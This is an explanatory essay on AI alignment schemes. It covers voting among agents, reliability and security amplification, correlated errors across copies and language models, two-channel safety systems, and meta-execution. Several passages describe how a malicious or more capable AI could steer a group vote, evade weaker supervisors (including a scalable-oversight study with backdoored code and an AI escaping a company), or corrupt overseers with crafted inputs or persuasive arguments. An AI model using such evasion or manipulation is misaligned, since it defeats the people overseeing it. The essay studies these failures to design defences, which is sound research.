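Many tasks require a series of actions, and voting on each one separately may not be enough. Suppose three good agents are defending a network for a week. Each works out a different plan and proposes its first step. One proposes shutting down the mail server because of what it intends to do on the second day. Whichever step the group chooses, only the agent that proposed it knows how to continue.

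The group now depends on that one agent. A bad agent can exploit this by making an excellent first proposal. If the three first steps are equally good, it wins a third of the time and can do harm later, when the others can't carry on without it. A group of three contains exactly one bad agent with probability about 3ε, so a bad agent takes control with probability about ε, the same as if a single agent had worked without a vote.

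Christiano's solution requires the agents to develop a shared version of whatever private state would have guided a single agent, such as its plan, reasons and expectations. If one agent fails, the others can continue from this shared state. Each pair of agents could instead share such a state, as long as the third agent could decide between them if they later disagreed.

Building a consensus state is harder than approving an action, because the state has to contain everything later steps will need. The puzzle in the million-step experiment by Meyerson and colleagues had such a state, because the information passed to each call completely determined the next move. A research project or a negotiation has no equally compact description, and an agent may be unable to write down everything that guides its decisions.

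### When the bad agent is the cleverest

The scheme also assumes that the agents are about equally capable. Christiano considers a distribution that usually produces a friendly human but, with probability ε, produces a malicious superintelligence. If two humans and a superintelligence had to discuss what to do, the superintelligence would probably have far more influence than either human. He suspects that no scheme would work in this case.

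Drawing three agents makes the problem worse, because it roughly triples the chance that at least one is malicious. If a superior malicious agent determines the group's output 90% of the time, the group fails with probability about 2.7ε, compared with ε for one agent working alone.

A bad agent can also do damage without winning the vote. If the good agents make different proposals, it can tip the decision towards the one that is more likely to fail. Equally able good agents can counter this by preferring the better proposal. But a much cleverer agent can favour the proposal whose dangers are too subtle for the others to foresee, so they cannot compensate. Consensus sampling limits this kind of influence in a way that a conversation does not. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models can do no more than choose among T samples from the safe ones, or force an abstention. With T = 10,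 that choice carries about 3.5 bits of information per prompt.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones that try to evade them. They had language models play four games, each between a supervisor, called the Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini:

- In Mafia, five villagers discuss which player is secretly eliminating them and vote on whom to remove.
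- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for different answers.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a narrator decides what happens.

The study measured general ability by Elo rating, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. When Houdini led by 400 points, the estimated chance of successful supervision was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

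These percentages come from lines fitted to the results of individual games, and they assume the best possible chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Shorter steps are each more likely to succeed, but there are more of them and all must succeed, so a chain helps only if the game favours the Guard. For example, suppose that skill at a game rises point for point with general ability. If the Guard would have a 400-point advantage against an equally able Houdini, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 50% of the time, and two 200-point steps both succeed 58% of the time. If neither side would have an advantage at equal ability, the figures are 9% and 6%.

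The gap in ability only partly explains the low figures. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents won more often because more of their faulty programs worked, not because they hid the faults better. Mafia, the game most like Christiano's vote, is somewhat encouraging for agents of equal ability, since extra ability helped the villagers more than their hidden opponent. But Engels and colleagues told the models to behave deceptively instead of training them to do so, so the results may understate what a truly adversarial model could do.

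Copies of the same person are equally capable, so an HCH tree meets the condition as long as corruption doesn't make a person more capable. The condition could still fail for trained models if the rare bad policy is also unusually capable.

### Paying for reliability with capability

Unlike ordinary redundancy, which only adds computation, deliberation makes each agent's job harder, because the agents have to explain their proposals and criticise each other's as well as work on the problem. An agent with a day to answer might spend six hours explaining and criticising, and have 18 left to think. Running the agents in parallel doesn't recover the lost time, and Christiano was unsure whether anything else could.

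Reliability amplification therefore tends to make an agent safer but less capable, while capability amplification does the opposite. The hope is that alternating the two improves both. Suppose that one round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and costs Δ units of capability, and that one round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and adds Δ′ units. After m rounds of capability amplification and n rounds of reliability amplification, the agent is more capable than at the start if

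mΔ′ > nΔ,

and more reliable if

n log R > m log R′.

Both hold if the ratio n/m lies between log R′/log R and Δ′/Δ. Such a ratio exists exactly when the first of these numbers is smaller than the second, which rearranges to Christiano's condition:

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

When capability amplification reduces reliability by a given factor, it must add more capability than reliability amplification removes in restoring that factor.

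As an invented example, suppose capability amplification adds three points and multiplies the failure rate by ten, while reliability amplification subtracts one point and divides the failure rate by five. Using base-ten logarithms, the left side is 3/1 = 3 and the right side is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, so the condition holds. One round of each would add two points but double the failure rate. One round of capability amplification followed by two of reliability amplification adds one point and multiplies the failure rate by 10/25 = 0.4. Ten such cycles add ten points and reduce a failure rate of 0.1% to about one in ten million. If capability amplification added only 1.2 points, no mixture of the two would both add points and reduce the failure rate.

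The approval vote's value of R depends on how well good agents recognise each other. At the rates from Watts and Sokol's mathematics task, R is only about 1.6, so offsetting a tenfold rise in failures would take five rounds of voting. Five rounds would use 3⁵ = 243 agents, and each round would have to reduce capability by less than a fifth of the amount gained.

If the good agents always recognised each other, alternating votes with capability amplification would drive a small enough failure rate towards zero. Each vote would reduce the failure rate from ε to about 3ε², whereas each round of capability amplification multiplies it by a constant. Suppose that constant is ten, and that two rounds make up for the capability lost in one vote. A cycle then turns ε into about 300ε², which is an improvement if ε is below 1/300. Starting from 0.1%, the first cycle lowers the failure rate to 0.03%,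 and later cycles lower it much faster. If recognition is imperfect, each vote divides the failure rate by a roughly fixed factor, so the reduction no longer accelerates.

Christiano called his condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". The condition also treats the four quantities as constants, although voting must eventually stop improving reliability, because neither the original person nor the learning procedure is perfectly reliable. He added the approval vote to the code for ALBA, his proposed method for training an aligned AI system. The code runs on stand-ins for powerful AI, so it clarifies the procedure but doesn't test it. The notes to Christiano's *alba* describe the system as theoretical, with "a number of deal-breaking problems".

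### Whether training already removes some errors

Explicit votes might be unnecessary if training made the learner more reliable than its teacher. Christiano pointed out that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good actions, already does this to some extent. Suppose rewards run from zero to one and the overseer who gives them fails 1% of the time. These failures change an action's average reward by at most 0.01, so a system that maximises average reward should still avoid very bad actions. A perfect imitator, however, would copy the overseer's failures too.

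In 2019, the software developer Richard Möhn started a project called Farlamp to learn when a cycle of amplification and distillation raises or lowers the failure rate, and so whether the cycle needs explicit reliability amplification. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to take the program from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's toy experiments, convert it from supervised learning, which trains on example answers, to reinforcement learning, and introduce failures by the overseer.

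Möhn's reported experiments used the original supervised method with a tiny model. In one task, permutation powering, the model works out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same reshuffle. According to the notes to Möhn's *amplification*, the adapted code needed about 4,000 training steps to approach 100% accuracy, or around 25 minutes on a computer without a graphics processor. Möhn added code to make the overseer give wrong answers at a chosen rate, and compared the model with the overseer training it.

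*Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* reports that the model became more reliable than its overseer and calls this encouraging. Möhn nevertheless thought the experiments offered few insights. Small models and easy tasks made mistakes quick to find and correct, but most of the other results either confirmed what Möhn already understood about the code or were useless because of errors in the set-up.

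The project didn't get much further. Christiano funded nine months of Möhn's work between January 2019 and January 2020, and two other funds then turned down applications for more. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Möhn (2020) blames a lack of results, professional relationships, and training in mathematics, machine learning and research methods. The experiments support a limited claim about supervised learning on toy tasks, but they don't answer the question about reinforcement learning that motivated the project.

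A natural explanation for the positive result is that when an overseer is wrong 10% of the time and its errors follow no pattern, the right answer is still the most common one in the training data. A model that learns the underlying rule will reproduce the right answer and leave out the errors, much like a majority vote over similar examples. The research group EleutherAI describes the same possibility for strong models that learn from weaker supervisors, but notes that a strong model could instead learn the supervisor's mistakes, because doing so would help it predict its training data. This is most likely when the mistakes follow a pattern.

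Permutation powering also has exactly one right answer to each question. For a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally common in the training data, a model that imitates the data accurately will give the bad answer 1% of the time. Taking the model's most likely answer wouldn't help, because the bad one is as likely as any other.

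## Inputs that make every copy fail together

Every calculation so far has treated the copies' failures as independent. But copies of one person have the same weaknesses, so they tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose that 1% of inputs make each copy fail 90% of the time, and that each copy fails only 0.1% of the time on the rest. For any given input, the copies still fail independently. Over all inputs, one copy fails

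0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.0%

of the time. Anyone who knew only this average would expect a three-way majority vote to fail 0.03% of the time. Its actual failure rate is

0.01 × 0.972 + 0.99 × 0.000003 ≈ 0.97%.

The vote removes nearly all failures on ordinary inputs, but those were only a tenth of all failures. On the bad inputs, each copy fails 90% of the time, so voting raises the failure rate to 97%, and adding more voters raises it further.

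| Copies voting | Failure rate expected from the average | Actual failure rate | Failure rate on bad inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.999% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.972% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.991% | 99.1% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 0.999% | 99.9% |

With nine copies, the vote is very slightly less reliable than a single copy. The expected failure rate is one in about 80 million inputs, but the actual rate is one in 100.

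Whole safety measures can also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, this happens 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

### Programs that failed on the same tests

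Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. They proposed protecting critical systems against programming mistakes by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once, and taking a majority vote. The calculations behind this method, called N-version programming, assumed that independently written programs would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that doesn't follow. They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If Q(x) is the probability that x comes up in use, a majority of N randomly chosen versions fails with probability

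P = Σₓ Q(x) · Σⱼ C(N, j) θ(x)ʲ (1 − θ(x))ᴺ⁻ʲ,

where j runs from (N + 1)/2 to N. The calculation above is this formula with two levels of difficulty, 0.9 and 0.001. For two versions, the chance that both fail is simply

p² + σ²,

where p is the average difficulty and σ² its variance. Two versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. In the example above, p² is 0.01%, but both of two copies fail on 0.81% of inputs. Nearly all of that comes from the variance.

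Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs can make extra versions much less effective. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a program fails on one in 5,000 inputs on average, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Using five versions then reduces failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough under independence.

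But voting does eventually work in that illustration, because no input defeats a majority of programmers. As the number of versions grows, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs with a difficulty above one half, plus half the share at exactly one half. Inputs with a difficulty below one half make voting less efficient, while those above it cause failures that adding versions can't eliminate.

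*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before it was run on a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with roughly 125 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates.

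Some of the shared mistakes were reasoning errors that the specification didn't cause. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Programmers at both universities made the same kinds of mistake, so separating the teams geographically didn't help.

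Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, but not N-version programming itself. Their data support keeping the method, since at most eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test and a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed.

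These experiments used random tests, so their results fairly represent the mistakes that copies share when no one is attacking them. The encouraging results don't apply to attacks, because an attack has a difficulty above one half almost by definition.

### Mistakes that language models share

A tree of models could in principle use different models at different nodes. How much this would help depends on whether models from different companies fail on the same inputs.

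*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

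Comparing models of different accuracy fairly takes some care, because two very accurate models agree most of the time whether or not they have anything in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the chance that two models choose the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities. The correction, c_exp, is the same chance for two unrelated models that match the actual pair in the average probability they give the right answer and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If each question has four options and each model gives the right one 80% on average, then c_exp = 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.65. If c_obs is 0.75, κ is about 0.28, compared with zero for unrelated models.

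Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. This bias matters for any tree in which some nodes check the work of others.

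Studies from 2026 mostly support the finding that models share mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had 15 models estimate unfamiliar quantities, matches Eckhardt and Lee's picture most closely. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered independently around its own average. But different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after reducing the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than other models.

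Shared errors can severely weaken voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges.

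*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of discount. If any two votes have correlation γ, then n votes are as concentrated as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With γ = 0.4, nine voters are worth about two. The value can never exceed 1/γ, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand voters are worth only about ten.

People seem to be more varied than models, at least as forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That is a point in favour of a tree with many different people, but HCH consists of copies of one person.

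Errors do not always become more correlated as models improve. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, while those of the two best, a Claude model and a Gemini model, had a correlation of 0.12. Anyone relying on better models to fail independently would still need to measure the correlation on the task at hand.

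### Replacing copies with different people

If copies of one person share all their weaknesses, an obvious reply is to fill the tree with different people or different models. For two versions produced in different ways, the chance of a joint failure is

p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where the covariance measures how far the same inputs are difficult for both. It can even be negative, if each tends to be strong where the other is weak, and then a pair does better than independence would predict.

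Suppose three people each have their own 1% of bad inputs, with no overlap and the same failure rates as before. Each bad input is then bad for only one of them, so the vote fails about 0.006% of the time, compared with 0.97% for three copies of one person. If a tenth of each person's bad inputs are bad for all three, the failure rate rises to 0.10%. That is still almost ten times lower than with three copies, but nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared bad inputs.

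Real models overlap a good deal, even when they come from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and measured how often both accepted the same false claim. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

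p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim in 9.8% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%. Halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%, so greater accuracy helps more here than greater diversity.

This example uses the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. Choosing models from different families reduced joint errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, it increased them slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

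The study also offers a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The experimenters show each model a claim and its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", in cases where exactly one is true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But a model that accepts only the false claim passes the check just as a correct model does, so the check would miss a corrupted node that lies consistently.

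Choosing models for measured diversity works better than choosing them by brand. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well their answers compressed together, after correcting for length and the mix of characters. Models whose answers compressed poorly together shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions. Groups of five chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. This improvement is useful but far smaller than the hundredfold reductions that reliability amplification is meant to achieve.

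Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 when judging which of two answers was better. The correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was 0.07. However, the groups with the most independent errors didn't always have the most accurate majority vote, because the added models were weaker.

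A vote cannot return a right answer that no member of the group gives, however varied the group is. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that none of the 67 models solved 17 of the 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%, so pairwise measurements can understate how often all the models fail together. With only 17 such problems, though, a few errors in the answer key would change the 5.2% figure considerably.

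Diversity helps even less against an attacker. The calculation with three people assumed random inputs, which rarely fall in the shared 0.1%. An attacker who finds that region can use it every time. Even if no single argument works on all three people, one long input could contain a different argument for each, if the arguments don't interfere with each other. The attacker then has to find two attacks to win a three-way vote, which might take twice the effort of finding one, but not the square of it. Diversity is worth having against chance errors and probably makes attacks harder, but the effort an attack takes doesn't multiply the way independent failure rates do.

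### A simple channel that might be perfect

Nuclear engineers have used a different kind of variety. Britain's Sizewell B power station has two systems that can each shut down its reactor alone. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no mistakes. Engineers instead required it to fail no more than once in every thousand times it was needed. The backup does much less and uses no software, which makes it simple enough that it might have no design faults.

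Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show that this arrangement permits a multiplication that two ordinary systems don't. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. "Perfect" means that B never has a critical failure on any input, however long it runs. If B is perfect, the pair can't fail. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails whenever A does. Therefore

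P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The last step needs A's failure on an input to be independent of whether B is perfect. This differs from the assumption of independent failures that Knight and Leveson refuted. When A fails, the input was probably a difficult one, so an ordinary second channel would be more likely to fail on it too. But whether B is perfect was fixed when engineers built it, so a difficult input is no evidence about whether B has a flaw.

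This reasoning treats the two probabilities as known. In practice, safety assessors have to estimate them, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood what the system was for, the designers of B may have misunderstood it as well. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such common causes, which gives an overall bound of approximately

C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

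The suggested cautious value for C is 10⁻⁵. If A fails once in 1,000 times and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 2 in 100,000, half of which is C.

For a tree, A could be the group of nodes that writes an answer and B a small program that can block it. Suppose the group fails on 1% of random inputs and the program has a 5% chance of containing a flaw. Ignoring common causes, the chance that a bad answer gets through is then at most 0.05%. If an attacker chooses the input, the group's failure rate may approach 100%, but the bound rises only to 5%. This is an advantage over voting, where the attacker's choice of input defeats all the protection at once. However, the 5% is the chance that the program is flawed at all, rather than a separate risk for each input, so if the program is flawed, the same attack may work every time.

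The difficulty is finding a suitable B. Engineers can precisely define a reactor's safe state, and a simple device can put the reactor in it. A program can check that a tree's answer contains only commands from an approved list. But nobody knows how to write a short program that recognises manipulation or bad economic policy advice, and a person reading arbitrary text is about as far from a possibly perfect channel as a component can be. Pairing therefore suits narrow, well-defined dangers.

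### Giving each voter a different part of the input

Voting fails under attack because all the copies read the same text. If each copy reads a different part, an attacker who controls one part can corrupt only one vote. Suppose a question comes with 20 web pages, and 20 copies each read one page and answer independently. The attacker wrote some of the pages but can't alter the rest.

Let the leading answer have n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. In the worst case, each corrupted page moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the gap by two. The leader is certain to survive t corrupted pages if

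n₁ − t > n₂ + t, or t < (n₁ − n₂)/2.

An answer that leads 13 votes to 4 survives four corrupted pages, which at worst leave it ahead 9 to 8, but a fifth can reverse the result. If the attacker can only add pages, not replace them, each one reduces the gap by one, so the answer survives eight additions. If the pages overlap so that one corrupted passage reaches d readers, each passage can reduce the gap by 2d, and the answer survives t corrupted passages when t < (n₁ − n₂)/(2d), where n₁ and n₂ are the vote counts for the leading answer and the runner-up.

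By the same guarantee, someone who sees a gap of nine and believes that at most four pages are corrupt can conclude that the uncorrupted pages would have produced the same winner.

This guarantee holds even if every reader of a corrupted page does exactly what the attacker wants. In 2024, Xiang and colleagues applied the idea to language models that look up documents before answering. The model answers from each passage separately, and a program combines the answers to limit the influence of any one passage. Researchers call such a defence "certified" because the guarantee covers every text the attacker could have written.

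Random failures use up some of the vote's margin against an attacker. Take a yes-or-no question with 21 pages, all of which would lead an uncorrupted reader to the right answer. If the attacker controls five pages, six of the 16 remaining readers would have to fail by chance to change the result. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this happens in fewer than one in 100 trillion votes. If the attacker controls ten pages, one chance failure among the other 11 readers is enough, and the vote goes wrong 1.1% of the time.

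Real pages are less helpful than this. If an honest page leads its reader to the right answer with probability a, and the attacker controls a share r of all pages, a large vote reliably comes out right only if

(1 − r)a > ½,

assuming the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree. At a = 80%, the attacker must control less than 37.5% of the pages. Collecting more pages helps against an attacker who can write only a fixed number, but not against one whose share stays the same.

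A more basic limitation of the method is that each part has to contain enough information to answer the question. This is true of a well-known fact that appears on 20 websites, but not of a log file in which a single line reveals the intruder, because only one reader sees that line and the other 19 honestly report nothing unusual. The method also fails for a contract whose seventh clause changes the meaning of the second. And if the attacker wrote the whole input, every part is corrupt and there is no honest majority. Meta-execution, in which many nodes each see a small piece and pass results to one another, is meant to keep the pieces separate without requiring each one to be sufficient.

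### How hard a bad input is to find

The 1% in the opening example is the share of inputs that are bad, which matters little when an attacker chooses the inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over Q, the mix of inputs that occurs in normal use. An attacker replaces Q with a different mix, made up entirely of bad inputs if possible. With only bad inputs, the three-way vote fails 97% of the time, however rare those inputs are among all possible messages.

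In a 2016 exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, hoped that controlling AI would not literally require systems to withstand hostile inputs. Christiano replied that it depends on the adversary, since a sufficiently powerful one can always win, for example by breaking into the building. He would be satisfied with a system that could withstand adversaries no smarter than the best AI that could be built with the available computing power.

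Dai doubted that this made the problem easier. The two ways he knew to secure a computer system were to prove it secure and to find its weaknesses before the attacker does. A proof would need a precise statement of "no cleverer than the best available AI", which is hard to give. And defenders can't expect to find every weakness that a cleverer attacker could. Christiano's best candidate at that point was adversarial training, in which a "red team" searches for inputs that cause failures and the system learns from them. Dai objected that a red team finds only the kinds of weakness it is good at finding, and that the people judging its work may not recognise some catastrophes.

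Christiano responded by looking for a process that makes attacks harder to find with each use. He first described the aim as starting with a system that handles most inputs well and shrinking the set of bad inputs. But he thought "density of bad inputs" should be defined precisely as "difficulty of finding a bad input". The system should behave acceptably, with high probability, on inputs from any source that is sufficiently easy to sample from.

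The two measures agree for an attacker who can only guess. If one message in a million is bad, such an attacker needs about a million attempts on average. The measures differ when the attacker has a better method. A threat against a node's family might be an extremely rare string, yet anyone can write one in a minute. Conversely, an attack that depends on knowing a secret might be hard to find even if many versions of it exist.

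This change of measure answers part of Dai's objection. The defenders no longer have to list every weakness, but they do need an argument that each round of amplification makes weaknesses harder to find. If each round made the search a thousand times longer, three rounds would lengthen a one-minute search to about 1,900 years, though attacks would still exist. *Universality and security amplification* sets the goal of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members and can then serve as a member of a larger group.

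Christiano expected the process to remove, at best, only the weaknesses that come from the human overseer. Training a model to imitate the group could introduce new weaknesses, and any particular type of model may have a limit to how robust it can become. He regarded both as separate problems that would need their own solutions.

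## Breaking an input into pieces that no node sees whole

In October 2016, Christiano proposed meta-execution as a way to build a group of nodes that is harder to attack than any of its members. Each node sees a small piece of the input and refers to the rest by pointers, labels such as [x] that stand for text the node hasn't read. The nodes then combine what they learn.

### Reading a sentence without seeing it

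The basic unit of meta-execution is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to other nodes. A node can open a pointer and read the message behind it, start a new node, or send a message to another node and read the reply. It finishes by replying to whoever asked the question. Opening a message reveals its text but leaves any pointers inside it closed.

Suppose the input is the sentence "Ada is not playing solitaire", and the tree has to decide whether the sentence affirms or denies something. The pointer [c] stands for the sentence's characters.

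| Node | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Root | "Does the sentence with characters [c] affirm something or deny it?" | Leaves [c] closed and asks another node to split it into words |
| Splitting node | "Split [c] into words" | Asks other nodes whether each character is a space, then returns five pointers, [w1] to [w5] |
| Five word nodes | One word each, such as "not" | Answer questions about their own word |
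| Grammar node | "The sentence with words [w1] to [w5]" | Asks the word nodes which words are names, verbs or negations, then returns "the assertion that [x] satisfies the property [y]" |
| Root | The grammar node's reply | Opens [y], reads "does not satisfy the property [z]" and answers "deny" |

[z] refers to the message "is currently performing the action [v]", and [v] refers to "playing [g]". The root opens neither message. One node has read "not", another "playing" and another "solitaire", but no node has read the three words together.

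Any node that can see a pointer may open it, so the protection depends on the root choosing to leave [c] closed. Christiano later removed much of this discretion in *Universality and security amplification*, where people in the tree can respond only to the billion most common questions, and anything longer or more unusual has to reach them in pieces.

Each node also has a budget of operations. The first node might start with a billion, and opening a pointer or sending a message uses one. A node that asks a question must give the recipient part of its own budget, and a node that runs out must reply immediately, even if only to report that it needed more.

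Messages and nodes never change. When a node answers a question, the system keeps the original and creates a new copy that remembers the exchange. If a node reads something harmful, its parent can therefore send later questions to the original, which hasn't read it.

The tree's final reply is also a message, which the system has to turn into ordinary text or an action. It does this by asking for the first character, then for that character's numerical code, then whether the number is zero and whether it is odd or even. If a node replies with anything other than yes or no, the system asks again. A 100-character answer takes well over a thousand questions. A corrupted node can still lie, but it can't fit a persuasive paragraph into a yes-or-no answer.

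Reading every message word by word would be very slow, and Christiano doesn't expect one group to do it all. In the first round of amplification, a group might split a thousand-word message into sentences and give each sentence to one node. The next round replaces each of those nodes with a group that splits its sentence into words. A group can take more care when its task is smaller.

### What an attacker no longer controls

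An attacker who writes directly to a person chooses every word that person reads. In meta-execution, only the nodes that open raw pieces of the input read the attacker's own words. What the other nodes read depends on both the input and the earlier nodes, which write the sub-questions and summaries and try to avoid writing anything that would corrupt a copy of themselves. To reach a node deep in the tree, an attacker must find an input that leads benign nodes, each working on a fragment, to write the attack themselves.

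Christiano wants protection against weaknesses that nobody has found, because the attacker may be cleverer than the defenders. The nodes could watch for a known weakness, but for unknown ones they have to rely on general habits, such as keeping pointers closed and rewording whatever they pass on.

The starting agent also has to be fairly secure. If ordinary inputs often corrupted it, the careful nodes would be unreliable. Christiano thinks people meet this condition, since other people can't reliably exploit them. He considers three imaginary weaknesses and asks whether meta-execution would make each one much harder to exploit.

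### A phrase that corrupts its reader

Suppose a node fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". Splitting a sentence that contains them keeps the three words apart at first, but a node might put them back together later, for example in a summary. Christiano proposes that nodes choose their wording partly at random. If a node picks at random among five equally good options for each of the three words, it writes that exact phrase one time in 125.

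The attacker then has to create a situation in which the nodes will probably write the phrase themselves, even though they vary their wording. That is likely to be much harder than writing it directly, especially if the phrase is long or unusual.

Christiano also considers a node that fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. If it sees the letters one at a time, it may work normally until it reaches "not playing so", then fail when it guesses how the phrase ends. Random wording doesn't prevent such a guess, although a node that sees only one word has less text to guess from.

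Rewording can't keep common phrases out of a long computation. If the words "one more" corrupted a node, Christiano would consider that node too insecure to start with. Names and technical terms are also hard to reword, so a node has to refer to them with pointers instead.

If each message has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a rare phrase by chance, a computation with 100,000 messages has a 9.5% chance of containing it at least once. These failures are random, so the tree still needs reliability amplification. If three copies handle each message with independently chosen wording, and a perfect majority vote decides between them, two or more copies fail on the same message about three times in a trillion. The chance of a bad vote anywhere in the computation falls to about one in three million.

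Meta-execution therefore only has to reduce each attack's chance of success on a given node to well below one half, because repeated voting can correct the remaining failures.

### An argument that convinces too well

Rewording an argument doesn't protect against harm caused by its meaning. At some point the tree has to judge the argument as well as parse it, and a far more intelligent system might be able to persuade a person of almost anything, even if arguments from other people usually make that person's beliefs more accurate.

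Christiano hopes that nodes can also judge arguments through pointers. A node might receive the question "Does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" It could ask whether [a] has the form "every [p] is a [q]", whether [b] has the form "[r] is a [p]", and whether [x] has the form "[r] is a [q]". If all three do, the conclusion follows whatever [p], [q] and [r] stand for, and the node has read nothing persuasive. Other nodes must still judge whether the premises are true, ideally seeing only one premise each.

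Few important arguments are this tidy. Christiano thinks abstract evaluation of real arguments is much more likely to be impossible, so that people have to read them directly, than to be possible but give the wrong result.

Even if breaking up the input works, an argument might still persuade a node when it shouldn't. Christiano's test is whether a person who fully understood how they had evaluated the argument would still think it should have persuaded them. The person looks at a record of their own reasoning, such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]", and judges whether those steps justify the conclusion. If one step contains a smaller persuasive trick, another round of amplification can break that step up. But the person might also misjudge whether the steps justify the conclusion.

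An attacker could try to exploit that second mistake at every level. The argument would convince the person, as would a record of how they evaluated it, and a record of how they evaluated that record. If such an argument exists, attacking the tree is never harder than finding the argument, no matter how many more rounds of amplification are added.

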